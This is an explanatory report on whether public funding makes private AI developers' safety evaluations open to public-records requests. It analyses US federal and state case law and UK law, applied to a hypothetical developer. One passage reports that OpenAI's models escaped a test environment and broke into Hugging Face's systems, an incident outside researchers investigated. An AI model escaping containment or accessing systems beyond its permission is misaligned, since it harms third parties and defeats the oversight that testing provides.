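# Public disclosure obligations for AI developers that receive public funds

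## Public support, safety evaluations and four routes to disclosure

Public disclosure obligations are any legal duties that require a private AI developer to publish documents, or provide them on request, after it receives government support. That support can be research grants, free time on public supercomputers, purchases or investments. The documents considered here are safety evaluations, which test AI models for abilities or tendencies that could lead to serious harm, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. They include the methods, results and conclusions of those tests.

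Public funding alone rarely gives the public a right to read a developer's safety evaluations. A company that takes a grant ordinarily remains a private company, and its files remain its own. Exceptions depend on what the money was for, who holds the document and what the recipient signed. Outsiders learn most of what they know about safety evaluations in other ways. Sometimes a developer chooses to publish, or an outside tester publishes on terms the developer accepted. Increasingly, statutes require large developers to publish whether or not they have received public money.

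### What an evaluation file contains

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon first writes a test design, which sets the questions or tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets and the score at which the company would treat it as dangerous. Running the test produces raw transcripts, which are the complete text of what the testers entered and the model returned, and logs of elicitation, the prompting and extra training with which testers try to draw out the most a model can do. Graders turn the transcripts into scores. Other staff write up conclusions, perhaps recommending release, delay or stronger safeguards. The company may then publish a summary alongside the new model, but it usually keeps the other records private.

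*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. The records it lists as necessary for this work include results, transcripts, elicitation logs, records of decisions to deploy a model, incident reports, board minutes, unredacted versions of published reports, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

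A disclosure rule that covers only test scores reveals much less than one that covers transcripts. Charnock and colleagues point out that transcripts can show that a test relied on weak attacks or skipped part of the system, so that a reassuring result overstated how robust the safeguards were. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that testers who check only whether an AI agent booked the right flight may record a success and miss a huge mistake the agent made on the way. But transcripts are also the most dangerous part of the file to release, since a biology transcript may contain the instructions that the test was meant to keep out of circulation.

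### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues sort public reporting into four levels. They designed the scale for outside reviewers, but it works equally well for tests a developer runs on its own systems.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the public learns nothing, not even whether a review took place. The next level is a bare statement that a review occurred, giving the developer's name, the purpose and the dates but no findings. The paper argues that such a statement can do some harm, because readers may take participation as evidence that the company's practices were adequate. A summary report gives the scope, main findings, evaluators' access, limitations and recommendations, but leaves out most of the evidence. A detailed report adds the methods, the specific findings with the evidence and reasoning behind them, and the open questions, so that readers can judge whether the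 conclusions follow. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers would have a narrow right to redact sensitive material but could not remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

Disclosure has come close to the top of this scale at least once. In the summer of 2026 two research organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Their public account covered the investigation's scope, methods and evidence, the limits on their access, and the significance of the redactions. But Charnock and colleagues note that the terms let OpenAI redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. OpenAI could have used that power to prevent a detailed public report, but did not.

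Even a detailed report is someone's account of the underlying records. Public-records laws let anyone request documents from public bodies, and a successful request produces the documents themselves, minus anything the law allows the body to withhold. In principle, a records request can therefore reveal more than the best voluntary reporting, though whether one ever does so for a private developer is a separate question.

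### The forms that public support takes

A research grant funds a research project without requiring the recipient to deliver a product to the funder. The current US example is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), published on 8 October, names twelve projects that will share $159 million. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*, companies lead 19 of the first 278 Genesis projects, chosen in July, while universities lead 168 and government laboratories 87. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the only company leading one of the twelve October projects, and it will use its award to simulate a fusion device. It uses AI more than it develops general-purpose models, so the typical grant holder looks rather unlike the companies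 whose safety evaluations people most want to read.

A compute award is free or subsidised time on publicly funded computers. Britain's state venture fund, Sovereign AI, advertises up to one million hours on GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI models. On 5 November 2026 the fund gave investment and compute to Potential Sciences, a startup that models chemistry, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*. Such awards can come with the kind of conditions an investor would seek. New Business reported that the fund obtained a right of first refusal when six other startups received time on the national supercomputer network.

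Under a service contract, the government buys a defined product or service. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, arranged for each agency to get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. A contract at that price hardly supports the seller, while one at full price may be worth more to a company than any grant. An other transaction agreement also pays for work, but it is a US instrument specifically for research and prototypes. It is neither a standard contract nor a grant, and many of the usual procurement rules do not apply to it. In June 2025 the Defense Department used one to pay OpenAI up to $200 million to prototype AI for national-security tasks.

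Governments also take equity stakes and make loans. The state-owned British Business Bank put $20 million into Ineffable Intelligence, an AI developer led by the researcher David Silver, which was less than 2% of a $1.1 billion funding round. Sovereign AI also invested in the round, but the government will not disclose how much, according to Computer Weekly. In the United States, Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* lists 43 deals for stock, or for warrants convertible into stock, since the start of President Trump's second term. The largest semiconductor deal gave the government 9.9% of Intel. Some deals include loans, such as the Defense Department's $620 million loan to Vulcan Elements, a company in the magnet supply chain. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is also on the list, so a company can have both a federal grant and the federal government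 as an investor.

The big American AI developers may also become partly state-owned. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that leading AI companies should give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. The state would then own part of a developer without having funded it, and rules that apply to recipients of public money may not cover that case.

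Finally, a testing agreement gives a government institute access to a company's models. Usually no money changes hands, but the company gets expert testing at no charge. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two American agreements in 2024 with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the two older agreements were "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

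The public has gained less from these agreements than the government has. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the two companies' blog posts for the security improvements that followed the agency's tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported, and members of Congress had begun asking why in August.

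Companies also support the government. Industry partners have committed $2.5 billion to the Genesis Mission in computing time, access to models and similar contributions, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A company that only gives to the government in this way has received no public support.

### Four routes to disclosure

There are four ways in which the law might open a private developer's safety evaluation to the public:

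- The company counts as a governmental body, an organisation that must answer requests under a public-records law, and anyone can then ask for its documents.
- The company stays private, but its evaluation passes to a federal agency and becomes an agency record, which the agency must release on request unless an exemption applies.
- The company accepts a funding condition, a term in a grant, compute award or contract, that obliges it to publish or report its results.
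- A statute requires publication from every developer that meets some threshold, whatever its funding.

Public funding has a direct legal effect in only two of the four routes. It can help qualify a company as a governmental body, and it can come with disclosure conditions. An evaluation can become an agency record without any payment, because a company that shares its results under an unpaid testing agreement gives the government a copy, as a contractor would. The statutes mostly apply regardless of where a developer's income comes from. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model or on its number of users, and Illinois now requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits.

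None of the routes is easy. Charnock and colleagues warn that records law may open board minutes, incident reports and unredacted evaluations to compelled disclosure once a company shares them, which gives the company a reason to share less. Requesters also struggle to get the government's own papers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November 2026 the White House declined to produce key documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI models, despite an agreement reached with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a lawsuit under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

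### Company A

Rules are easier to judge when applied to a specific case. Company A is a fictional AI developer that has a yearly income of $2 billion and receives public support in four forms.

| Support | Size | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | $15 million a year, part of the $2 billion | Most of the $18 million budget of the team that runs biology evaluations |
| Service contract | $100 million a year, part of the $2 billion | Supplying the company's model to a government agency |
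| Compute award | Worth $40 million, given in kind | Time on publicly funded computers |
| Testing agreement | No payment | Lets a government institute test unreleased models |

These proportions were chosen to be awkward. The grant makes up 0.75% of the company's income but about 83% of the biology team's budget. The contract is nearly seven times as large as the grant and makes up 5% of income, but it buys a product and doesn't pay for safety testing as such. The compute award does not appear as income.

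Company A has no fixed nationality. Its grant, contract, computing time and testing agreement all come from whichever jurisdiction's rule is being applied, such as Texas, the United Kingdom or India. Otherwise the result would often depend on which government provided the support, and hardly at all on the content of the rule.

There are two files to consider. The first contains the biology team's test designs, transcripts, scores and conclusions, and is on Company A's own servers. The second contains the institute's results on the company's unreleased models. The institute holds that file and is part of government, so whether Company A is a public body does not matter for the second file.

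## When a private company counts as part of government

The most direct way to get Company A's biology file is to send Company A a public-records request. The company would have to answer only if the law treated it as a governmental body. Legislators mostly wrote their definitions with departments, boards and town councils in mind, and courts then had to decide whether those definitions covered private schools, charities and contractors that depend on public money or do public work. The federal test is the hardest for a requester to meet. State tests are looser and vary widely, while British law leaves much of the decision to ministers.

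### The federal control test

The federal FOIA applies to every "agency", a word that Congress widened in 1974 to include any "Government controlled corporation". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the members of Congress who settled the final wording explained in their report that it excluded corporations that receive federal money but are "neither chartered by the Federal Government nor controlled by it". Their example was the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a nonprofit that passed federal money on to public radio and television stations.

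Funding alone does not make a company an agency, and most disputes are about control. In *Rocap v. Indiek* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Federal Home Loan Mortgage Corporation (Freddie Mac) had to answer FOIA requests. Congress had created the company to buy mortgages from lenders, and presidential appointees made up its board. But a charter from Congress does not automatically make an organization an agency. In 1981, another federal appeals court held that the American Red Cross, which has a charter, was not an agency because the government did not substantially control or supervise its operations.

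The usual test of control comes from *United States v. Orleans* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a car accident. The Warren-Trumbull Council, an Ohio nonprofit that ran anti-poverty programmes, got all of its money from a federal agency, the Office of Economic Opportunity, though local supporters also contributed in kind. The council helped arrange a children's outing, and on the way home one of the cars hit a parked truck. An injured boy and his father sued the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim compensation for the negligence of federal employees. They could win only if the council was part of the federal government.

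The justices held unanimously that it was not. Their test, known as the control test, was whether the federal government supervised the council's "day-to-day operations". Federal officials regulated the council's hiring, accounting, lobbying and spending, and they had once stopped its funding until it reorganised and appointed a new chairman. The appeals court had thought that this last step went beyond what a customer can normally demand of a contractor, but the Supreme Court disagreed, because a funder can attach conditions to its money without taking over the recipient. Local people ran the programmes, and no employee of the federal agency could sit on the council's board.

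In *Forsham*, a dispute over a grant-funded diabetes study, the Court applied the same standard to FOIA. That choice is open to question because *Orleans* concerned the government's immunity from lawsuits, and courts read exceptions to that immunity narrowly, whereas Congress passed FOIA to widen public access. The requesters also never claimed that officials had supervised the study day to day, so the Court did not have to decide how much supervision would have been enough.

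Company A is far from counting as part of government. No official tells its staff which models to build or how to test them. The grant pays for most of the biology team's work, but the Warren-Trumbull Council remained private even though all of its money came from the federal government.

### The functional-equivalent test in the states

The most widely copied state test comes from Connecticut, where a group of taxpayers asked for the financial records of Woodstock Academy, their town's high school. The academy was legally a private corporation, and its former pupils elected the board. Cotter (1980), in *Board of Trustees of Woodstock Academy v. Freedom of Information Commission*, wrote for a unanimous Connecticut Supreme Court that the academy nonetheless worked as a public agency. The opinion lists four factors:

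- whether the organisation performs a governmental function
- the level of government funding
- the extent of government involvement or regulation
- whether government created the organisation

All four factors supported treating the academy as part of government. The town had no public high school and relied on the academy to provide the free education that the state constitution guarantees. Three towns paid 95.32% of its operating expenses, the state board of education certified it, and the legislature had chartered it in 1802.

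Cotter took the factors from federal decisions. One was a 1978 ruling that a medical review organisation counted as a federal agency even though private people had founded it and no official supervised it daily. The appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling in 1981, leaving Connecticut's test broader than the federal one it came from. Connecticut's legislators later wrote the test into their statute, which covers any person "to the extent" that they are the functional equivalent of a public agency. A requester may therefore be able to get records about one part of an organisation's work but not the rest.

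Later Connecticut decisions have made the test harder to meet. *FOIA Functional Equivalent Test* (Adams, 2020), a research report for the state legislature, collects them. The Connecticut Humane Society had a state charter from 1881 and enforced some laws against animal cruelty, but the state's highest court held in 1991 that it was private. The court reasoned that legislatures often chartered private bodies in the nineteenth century, that no statute required the society to do its enforcement work, and that the state did most of that work. The court also held that no single factor is essential, so a body with no public funding could still meet the test.

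Connecticut's appeals court has been reluctant to treat contractors as public agencies. In 1998 it held that a domestic violence charity was private, although much of its money was public, because the money paid for particular services under grants and contracts. Two years later it reached the same result for Envirotest, a company that was paid millions of dollars to run the state's vehicle emissions tests. State officials had offices at many of Envirotest's stations, but the court found that they were there "to evaluate rather than control" the company's work.

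Tennessee gives more weight to the kind of work an organisation does. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Cherokee Children & Family Services, Inc.* (2002), a newspaper asked for the leases, expenses and payments to directors of Cherokee, a nonprofit that helped poor families find subsidised child care. State officials had done this work themselves before hiring Cherokee. Private people had founded the nonprofit, its contracts denied that it was the state's agent, and officials did not fully control it. The Tennessee Supreme Court still opened all of Cherokee's records to the public. More than 99% of Cherokee's funding was public, its charter dedicated it to the state contracts, and every employee worked on them.

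The Tennessee judges worried that officials could escape the public-records law, deliberately or not, by handing their duties to a contractor. To prevent that, they adopted Connecticut's approach and called an organisation's public function the "cornerstone" of the analysis. But they warned that a business's records do not become public merely because it works for the government.

Ohio law presumes that a private organisation is not part of government. Anyone who argues otherwise must provide clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. Pfeifer (2006) set out this rule for the Ohio Supreme Court in *State ex rel. Oriana House, Inc. v. Montgomery*, after the state auditor requested personnel files and transaction records from Oriana House, a nonprofit that ran a county facility for holding and rehabilitating convicted offenders. Pfeifer accepted that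 this was historically a government job and that about 88% of the nonprofit's income of more than $25 million came from public sources. But the court ruled against the auditor, four to three, because private people had created Oriana House and no public body controlled its daily operations.

The dissenters had a good point about daily operations. A board of judges was supposed to administer the county's facility, but it had let Oriana House run it without oversight. At one point the nonprofit's chief executive was also the facility's director and signed its application for state money. The majority treated the lack of oversight as evidence that Oriana House was independent, but Chief Justice Moyer, who wrote the dissent, thought it showed that Oriana House was in effect the public facility. Under the majority's approach, a contractor's records become harder to obtain when the government neglects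 to supervise the contractor.

Requesters can still win in Ohio. In *State ex rel. Harm Reduction Ohio v. OneOhio Recovery Foundation* (2023), the Ohio Supreme Court opened the records of a nonprofit foundation that distributes the state's share of national opioid settlement money. The foundation was still waiting for the money, and its level of public funding was unclear. But according to Court News Ohio, the attorney general's office had given it $1 million in startup funding, and it appeared to work alongside RecoveryOhio, a state addiction initiative.

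Courts in different states can also disagree about the same kind of work. The Tennessee Court of Appeals' *Friedmann v. Corrections Corporation of America* (2009) quotes a finding that a company running prisons under contract was the functional equivalent of government, because running a prison is "exclusively and traditionally" a governmental activity. The Ohio court agreed that Oriana House did government work by holding convicted offenders, but didn't consider that enough to open its files. Texas judges also use the phrase "functional equivalent", but under a statute about public funding. In *Greater Houston Partnership v. Paxton*, Guzman limited that statute to organisations that public money helps to sustain.

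### Florida's rule for companies that act for an agency

Florida's public-records statute expressly covers private companies "acting on behalf of" a public agency, but courts still have to decide when a company is doing that. In the leading case, *News and Sun-Sentinel Co. v. Schwab, Twitty & Hanser Architectural Group, Inc.* (Kogan, 1992), a newspaper sought the records of an architecture firm that worked for a school board. The Florida Supreme Court weighed nine factors, including funding, function, control and creation. The others are whether the company works on public property, mixes public funds with its own, plays an integral part in the agency's decisions, and works for the agency's benefit or its own, and whether the agency has a substantial financial interest in the company. The Florida Attorney General tells officials that no single factor is decisive.

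The architects won because the school board had hired them for their professional services and had not handed over its own duties. A Florida appeals court reached the opposite result in *Stanfield v. Salvation Army* (1997), where a county had handed the charity its whole probation service for minor offenders. Much depends on whether a contractor helps an agency do its job or takes the job over.

Company A would almost certainly count as private in all of these states. Private founders created it, and public money makes up less than 6% of its income. Most of that money pays for a product that Company A also sells to everyone else, so in Florida its position would be much like that of the architects.

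A requester's strongest claim is probably that the biology team alone counts as part of government. The grant pays for about 83% of the team's budget, and Connecticut's "to the extent" wording leaves room for a claim about only part of an organisation. The requester could also argue, less convincingly, that the team does public work because governments run institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Company A is testing its own models, much as a carmaker crash-tests its own cars without doing the road-safety regulator's job.

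But if a state agency had a legal duty to test AI models and paid Company A to test other developers' models in its place, Company A would be doing the agency's job, as Cherokee did. A Tennessee or Florida court might well give the public access to the files on that work.

It is less clear whether a developer counts as part of government when a statute requires it to test its own models. The Connecticut judges thought it important that no law required the Humane Society to enforce anything, and a requester could argue that a developer with a legal duty to test is different. A duty imposed on every large developer is probably better seen as ordinary regulation, much like a duty to keep a factory safe. But judges weigh the factors of the functional-equivalent test case by case, so the answer will be uncertain until a court decides.

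### Constitutional tests answer a different question

American courts also decide when a private organisation is bound by the Constitution, which mostly restrains governments. Such rulings are a poor guide to whether public records laws apply, because an organisation can be part of government for one purpose and private for the other. People still sometimes use those rulings to argue about public records.

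In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued the passenger railway Amtrak for refusing to show his political advertisement on a billboard at Penn Station in New York. He had a free-speech claim only if Amtrak was part of the government, and Congress had declared in Amtrak's founding statute that it was not. The Supreme Court held that this declaration can settle Amtrak's status under laws that Congress writes, but that Congress cannot exempt a body from the Constitution this way. Amtrak was part of the government for free-speech purposes because a special law had created it to pursue government objectives, and because the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

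Congress made Amtrak's documents public separately from the decision, through a provision that applies FOIA to the company in any year in which it receives a federal subsidy. The provision is a rare example of a disclosure duty that follows from public money, and Congress wrote it specifically for Amtrak.

*Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982) shows that public funding counts for little in deciding whether the Constitution binds a private organization. A private school in Massachusetts taught pupils whom the public schools had trouble teaching. Public money covered at least 90% of its budget, and in one year 99%. Several employees claimed that the school had violated their constitutional rights by dismissing them. The Supreme Court held that the school had acted as a private employer, since neither the money nor the state's extensive regulation had caused the dismissals. The justices were deciding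 who was responsible for a particular decision. Woodstock Academy had similar finances, but the Connecticut judges were concerned with whether taxpayers could see what they were paying for.

The Constitution would not bind Company A under either approach. A ruling that it did would help a dismissed employee or a censored user much more than someone who wants to see a safety evaluation.

### Designation and special powers in the United Kingdom

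Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 works mainly from a list of public bodies, and judges do not add to it by weighing an organisation's functions and funding. Under section 5, a minister can designate an organisation that appears to exercise "functions of a public nature", or a contractor providing a service that is one of a public authority's own functions. The order specifies which functions or services it covers, and the Act does not apply to the organisation's other files.

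Ministers have rarely used this power. In 2011 they designated the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks and insurers, and UCAS, which handles university applications. They added Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, in 2015. In 2019 the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, urged the government to also designate contractors that perform public functions.

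A British requester would therefore need to persuade a minister before making a request to Company A. The government contract would give the minister little reason to agree, because the section covers contractors that provide services the department itself exists to provide, and a chatbot is a tool for the department's staff. Company A's tests of its own models are no closer to being a public function under British law than under Connecticut law.

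Separate regulations cover environmental information and define a public authority more broadly. Fish Legal, an anglers' group that takes legal action over pollution, asked English water companies for information about discharges and argued that these private companies had to answer. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that a private company performs public administrative functions if the law gives it special powers beyond those that private parties normally have. In 2015 a British tribunal applied that rule and held that the water companies were public authorities because they can, for example, force landowners to sell land and make byelaws.

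The tribunal also found that the government did not control the companies, although theirs is one of the most closely regulated industries in Britain. Government control would have been a separate reason to treat them as public authorities. Company A has no power to take anyone's land or make byelaws, so it does not meet the special-powers test either. Even if it did, the regulations would cover only environmental information, such as records of a data centre's emissions, which would exclude most of a biology evaluation.

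### A board majority

Of all the changes considered here, giving the US government the right to choose most of Company A's directors is the most likely to make the company a "Government controlled corporation", because Freddie Mac, which counted as one, had a board of presidential appointees. But this change would not be conclusive, because the President also appointed the directors of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which Congress gave as its example of a body that FOIA did not cover.

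How long the government kept its board majority would also matter. In *Lebron*, the Supreme Court contrasted Amtrak with Conrail, a freight railway. The government chose most of Conrail's directors only while it held enough of the company's debt. A federal rescue that gave the government temporary control of Company A's board would look more like Conrail.

The control test fits this case awkwardly because *Orleans* was about federal supervision of daily work, which directors rarely do. They set strategy and hire the people who run the company. The Warren-Trumbull Council had no federal directors, so the justices had no reason to say whether control of a board could replace daily supervision. In a state court, a board majority would weigh heavily as government involvement, but Company A would still have private founders and mostly private income.

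### A minority stake

A small government shareholding does very little to make a company part of government. The federal government owns 9.9% of Intel, and Intel's August 2025 announcement of the deal described the investment as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. Those terms give the government less control over Intel than the Office of Economic Opportunity had in *Orleans*. The same would be true if leading AI companies gave 5% of their shares to public funds, as Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting. The public would share in the profits without gaining a right to see the companies' files.

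Florida is a partial exception because one of its nine factors is whether an agency has a substantial financial interest in the company. If a state pension fund had a large holding in Company A, a requester could cite it, although most of the other eight factors would weigh against the request. In Britain, section 6 of the Freedom of Information Act covers companies that the public sector wholly owns. Ineffable Intelligence, in which the British Business Bank holds a small stake, falls well outside it.

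The rights attached to a share can matter more than the size of the holding. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer might let officials block the release of a model. Most of the tests would treat a veto as weaker than control, because it lets the government stop a decision but not make one. A court might still find control if the government held enough vetoes, and FOIA's definition has no clear rule for this.

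### A public laboratory that a company runs

Suppose a state legislature creates an AI safety laboratory, pays for it, and hires Company A to run it. The laboratory would be a governmental body in most states, since the government would have created it, funded it and set its purpose. It is less clear whether Company A must also answer records requests, and the Ohio and Tennessee decisions suggest different answers.

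This arrangement is close to the one in *Oriana House*. Ohio's law made the county's correctional facility a public office, at least for financial audits, but the nonprofit that ran it stayed private. An Ohio requester might therefore get any evaluations the laboratory keeps as its own records, but not Company A's working files.

The request would have a better chance in Tennessee, because running a public laboratory is the kind of delegated public work that worried the judges in *Memphis Publishing*. But the court in that case opened all of Cherokee's records only because everything Cherokee did was for the state, whereas Company A earns more than 90% of its income elsewhere. If Company A set up a subsidiary just to run the laboratory, the subsidiary would resemble Cherokee much more closely, and a court could open the subsidiary's files without opening the parent's.

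### Heavy regulation before release

Governments may come to demand much more of AI developers. Federal officials already test some unreleased models under voluntary agreements. If a law made such tests compulsory, required a government licence for each release and placed inspectors in Company A's offices, Company A would be among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country, but it would still be private under every test of government status described here.

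Regulation limits what a company may do or sets standards it must meet, but leaves its managers to decide how to comply. In *Orleans*, the Supreme Court relied on an earlier case about a county jail that held federal prisoners. The jail had to follow federal rules on their treatment, and federal officials could inspect it and force it to comply. But those officials did not supervise the jail's staff, so the staff were not federal employees. Company A would be in the same position under a licensing law, because its managers would still choose the staff, train the models and design the tests.

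State courts that count regulation as a factor set a similar limit. Adams reports that Connecticut's appeals court requires "direct, pervasive, continuous regulatory control" of the organisation's own work. In 1989, that court refused to treat a law firm advising a town on its bonds as part of government, because laws that regulate a profession in general do not count. If close supervision made a company a governmental body, anyone could request the internal files of banks, airlines and drug makers.

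The case is harder when officials make a company's decisions instead of only checking its work. The outside evaluators whom Charnock and colleagues want to place inside AI companies would have roughly an employee's access, but that alone would only let them observe, as the state officials at Envirotest's stations did. If the evaluators were civil servants who chose which tests Company A's biology team ran each week and could order a training run to stop, they would be making decisions that the company's managers normally make. A requester could then argue that the government supervised the biology team's work day to day, even though the rest of Company A remained private.

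## General support and payment for specific services

In Connecticut and Tennessee, public money is one of several factors that decide whether a private organisation counts as part of government. Texas and some other states give public money more weight. Their public-records laws cover organisations "supported in whole or in part by public funds", so whether a company that takes public money is covered depends on what "supported" means.

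Courts distinguish general support from payment for specific services, because otherwise "supported" would include everyone the government has ever paid. General support sustains an organisation or its activities without requiring specific goods or services in return. Payment for specific services buys defined and measurable goods or services. If a city gives an orchestra $500,000 a year to keep playing, that is general support and could make the orchestra a governmental body. Paying the orchestra $20,000 for a concert in the park could not, because the city is buying a specific service.

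Many agreements fall between a gift and a purchase. The fullest argument about how to classify them is in *Greater Houston Partnership v. Paxton*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided six to three in 2015.

### The Houston check registers

The Greater Houston Partnership is a private nonprofit that promotes business in the ten counties around Houston, like a chamber of commerce. It had an annual budget of about $11.7 million, and more than 90% of its revenue came from its roughly 2,100 member companies. The City of Houston hired it every year to attract employers and investment, for $196,250 a quarter. The city paid only after officials approved a report on the quarter's work, and it could pay less if some of the work was unsatisfactory. These payments made up less than 8% of the Partnership's revenue.

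In May 2008 a local resident, Jim Jenkins, asked the Partnership for its 2007 check register, the list of every check it had written that year. He later asked for the 2008 register too. The Partnership refused, arguing that it was a private business and the city was one of its clients. The state attorney general, who rules on disputed requests in Texas, sided with Jenkins, as did the trial court and an appeals court. The Texas Supreme Court reversed those decisions and let the Partnership keep its registers private.

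Justice Eva Guzman, who wrote for the majority, considered two dictionary meanings of "support". She rejected the first, to help pay an organisation's costs, because it would make a paper vendor with hundreds of clients a governmental body if it sold office supplies to a single state office. She adopted the second, to sustain. Under her reading, public funds support an organisation only if it could not do the same or similar work without them, though they need not be its only income. The Partnership did not qualify because it would have gone on promoting Houston for its members if the city had stopped paying.

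Guzman described this dependence in several ways. In one passage, an organisation depends on public money if it could not otherwise meet its financial obligations. In others, it depends on public money if it could not otherwise pursue its mission or perform similar services. These tests can give different results for a large organisation. A rich university would stay solvent if the state stopped paying for one of its cancer trials, but it might have to end the trial. The Partnership counted as private under every test, so the court did not have to choose between them.

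She also held that the Texas law covers a private organisation only if the organisation acts as the functional equivalent of government. This makes it harder for a requester to get records in Texas than the statute's wording suggests, since public money alone may not be enough.

The statute covers an organisation that "spends" public funds as well as one that they support. Both sides in the Houston case agreed that only "supported" mattered, and the judges did not interpret "spends". A vendor's fee becomes its own money once it has delivered the goods, but the recipient of a research grant usually has to spend the grant on the approved project. A requester could therefore argue that a grant recipient "spends" public funds even if it does not depend on them.

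### The football case behind the older test

Before 2015, Texas officials and lower courts relied on a test from a federal case about college football. After a recruiting scandal at Southern Methodist University, the reporter Carole Kneeland and several newspapers asked for the investigation files of the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) and the Southwest Athletic Conference. Four public universities in Texas belonged to both bodies and shared television and ticket money with them. Judge Politz, in *Kneeland v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1988), agreed that this was public money. To decide whether it was support, he looked at past opinions of the Texas attorney general and found three patterns of reasoning:

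- An organisation that receives public funds is a governmental body unless it owes a measurable amount of service for a certain amount of money, as a seller does under an ordinary contract.
- An organisation is a governmental body if its publicly funded relationship with government shows a common purpose, or makes it something like the government's agent.
- Some organisations are governmental bodies because they provide services that governments traditionally provide, as volunteer fire departments do.

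Politz admitted that the patterns could conflict and called their guidance "a mite uncertain". The NCAA's services were harder to measure than a pencil company's. But the NCAA wrote the rules of each sport, compiled statistics, ran championships and investigated rule-breaking. He thought these services were specific enough to count as a fair return for the universities' money, so the files stayed closed.

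Guzman declined to use the *Kneeland* test because she considered the word "supported" clear in context and thought the test had weak foundations. By her account, the district court in *Kneeland* had relied on five attorney general opinions that did not analyse the statute's wording. Later attorneys general then adopted the test from the federal ruling, and Texas courts followed them, without anyone analysing the statute's text.

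### Boyd's dissent

Three justices would have opened the registers. Boyd, dissenting in *Greater Houston Partnership v. Paxton*, accepted that ordinary vendors stay private, but he wanted to clarify the *Kneeland* test and keep it. State law makes the attorney general responsible for interpreting the public-records statute consistently, and Boyd thought that four decades of those interpretations deserved some respect. Under his version, an organisation, or a part of one, is a governmental body if it meets three requirements:

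- It receives public funds.
- The money subsidises its activities, and is not payment for specific goods or specific measurable services.
- Those activities serve a purpose that the organisation and the government share, and that each would pursue without the agreement.

Boyd's main objection to the majority concerned the words "in part". He argued that an organisation with several funders is sustained in part by each of them, even if it could survive losing any one. On his reading, the law would cover a corporate division even if public money were only 5% of its funding. Guzman replied that "in part" might describe a large corporation in which a single division depends on government money. But as Boyd pointed out, the legislature had already covered that case by including a "part, section, or portion" of an organisation, so her explanation makes "in part" nearly redundant.

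Boyd's argument about the statute's wording is stronger. Guzman worried that a modest city contract could make a private group's entire accounts public. Boyd thought the statute's limits would prevent this, because it exempts trade secrets and lets an organisation show that public money supports only one part of it. The Partnership had successfully used both protections in a 2004 dispute but claimed neither against Jenkins.

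The two opinions also differ on how much an agreement's wording matters. In their 2008 contract, signed a few months after Jenkins's first request, the Partnership and the city declared that the payments were not general support for the Partnership's other activities and that nothing in the contract made the public-records law apply. Boyd gave these clauses no weight, because otherwise any contractor could exempt itself by adding similar ones. He also gave no weight to the labels "grant" and "payment", though he thought a true grant would meet his subsidy requirement most easily.

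### When the product is research or advice

Research and advice are harder to measure than goods such as pencils, because a buyer cannot specify the findings in advance and may want help with whatever comes up. The Partnership, for example, had promised to identify new business opportunities, make its research staff available for the city's marketing reports, and help the mayor with economic projects on request.

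Guzman treated phrases like these as headings. The contract listed tasks beneath them, such as hosting ten recruiting trips and building relationships with 25 leading companies based elsewhere, and she considered this typical of service contracts. She warned that under Boyd's approach, sellers of consulting, advertising or legal work could rarely show that their services were specific and measurable. Boyd thought the open-ended promises were the main ones. The city paid the same fee regardless of how much work the Partnership did, and the quarterly reports listed work the Partnership had chosen to do.

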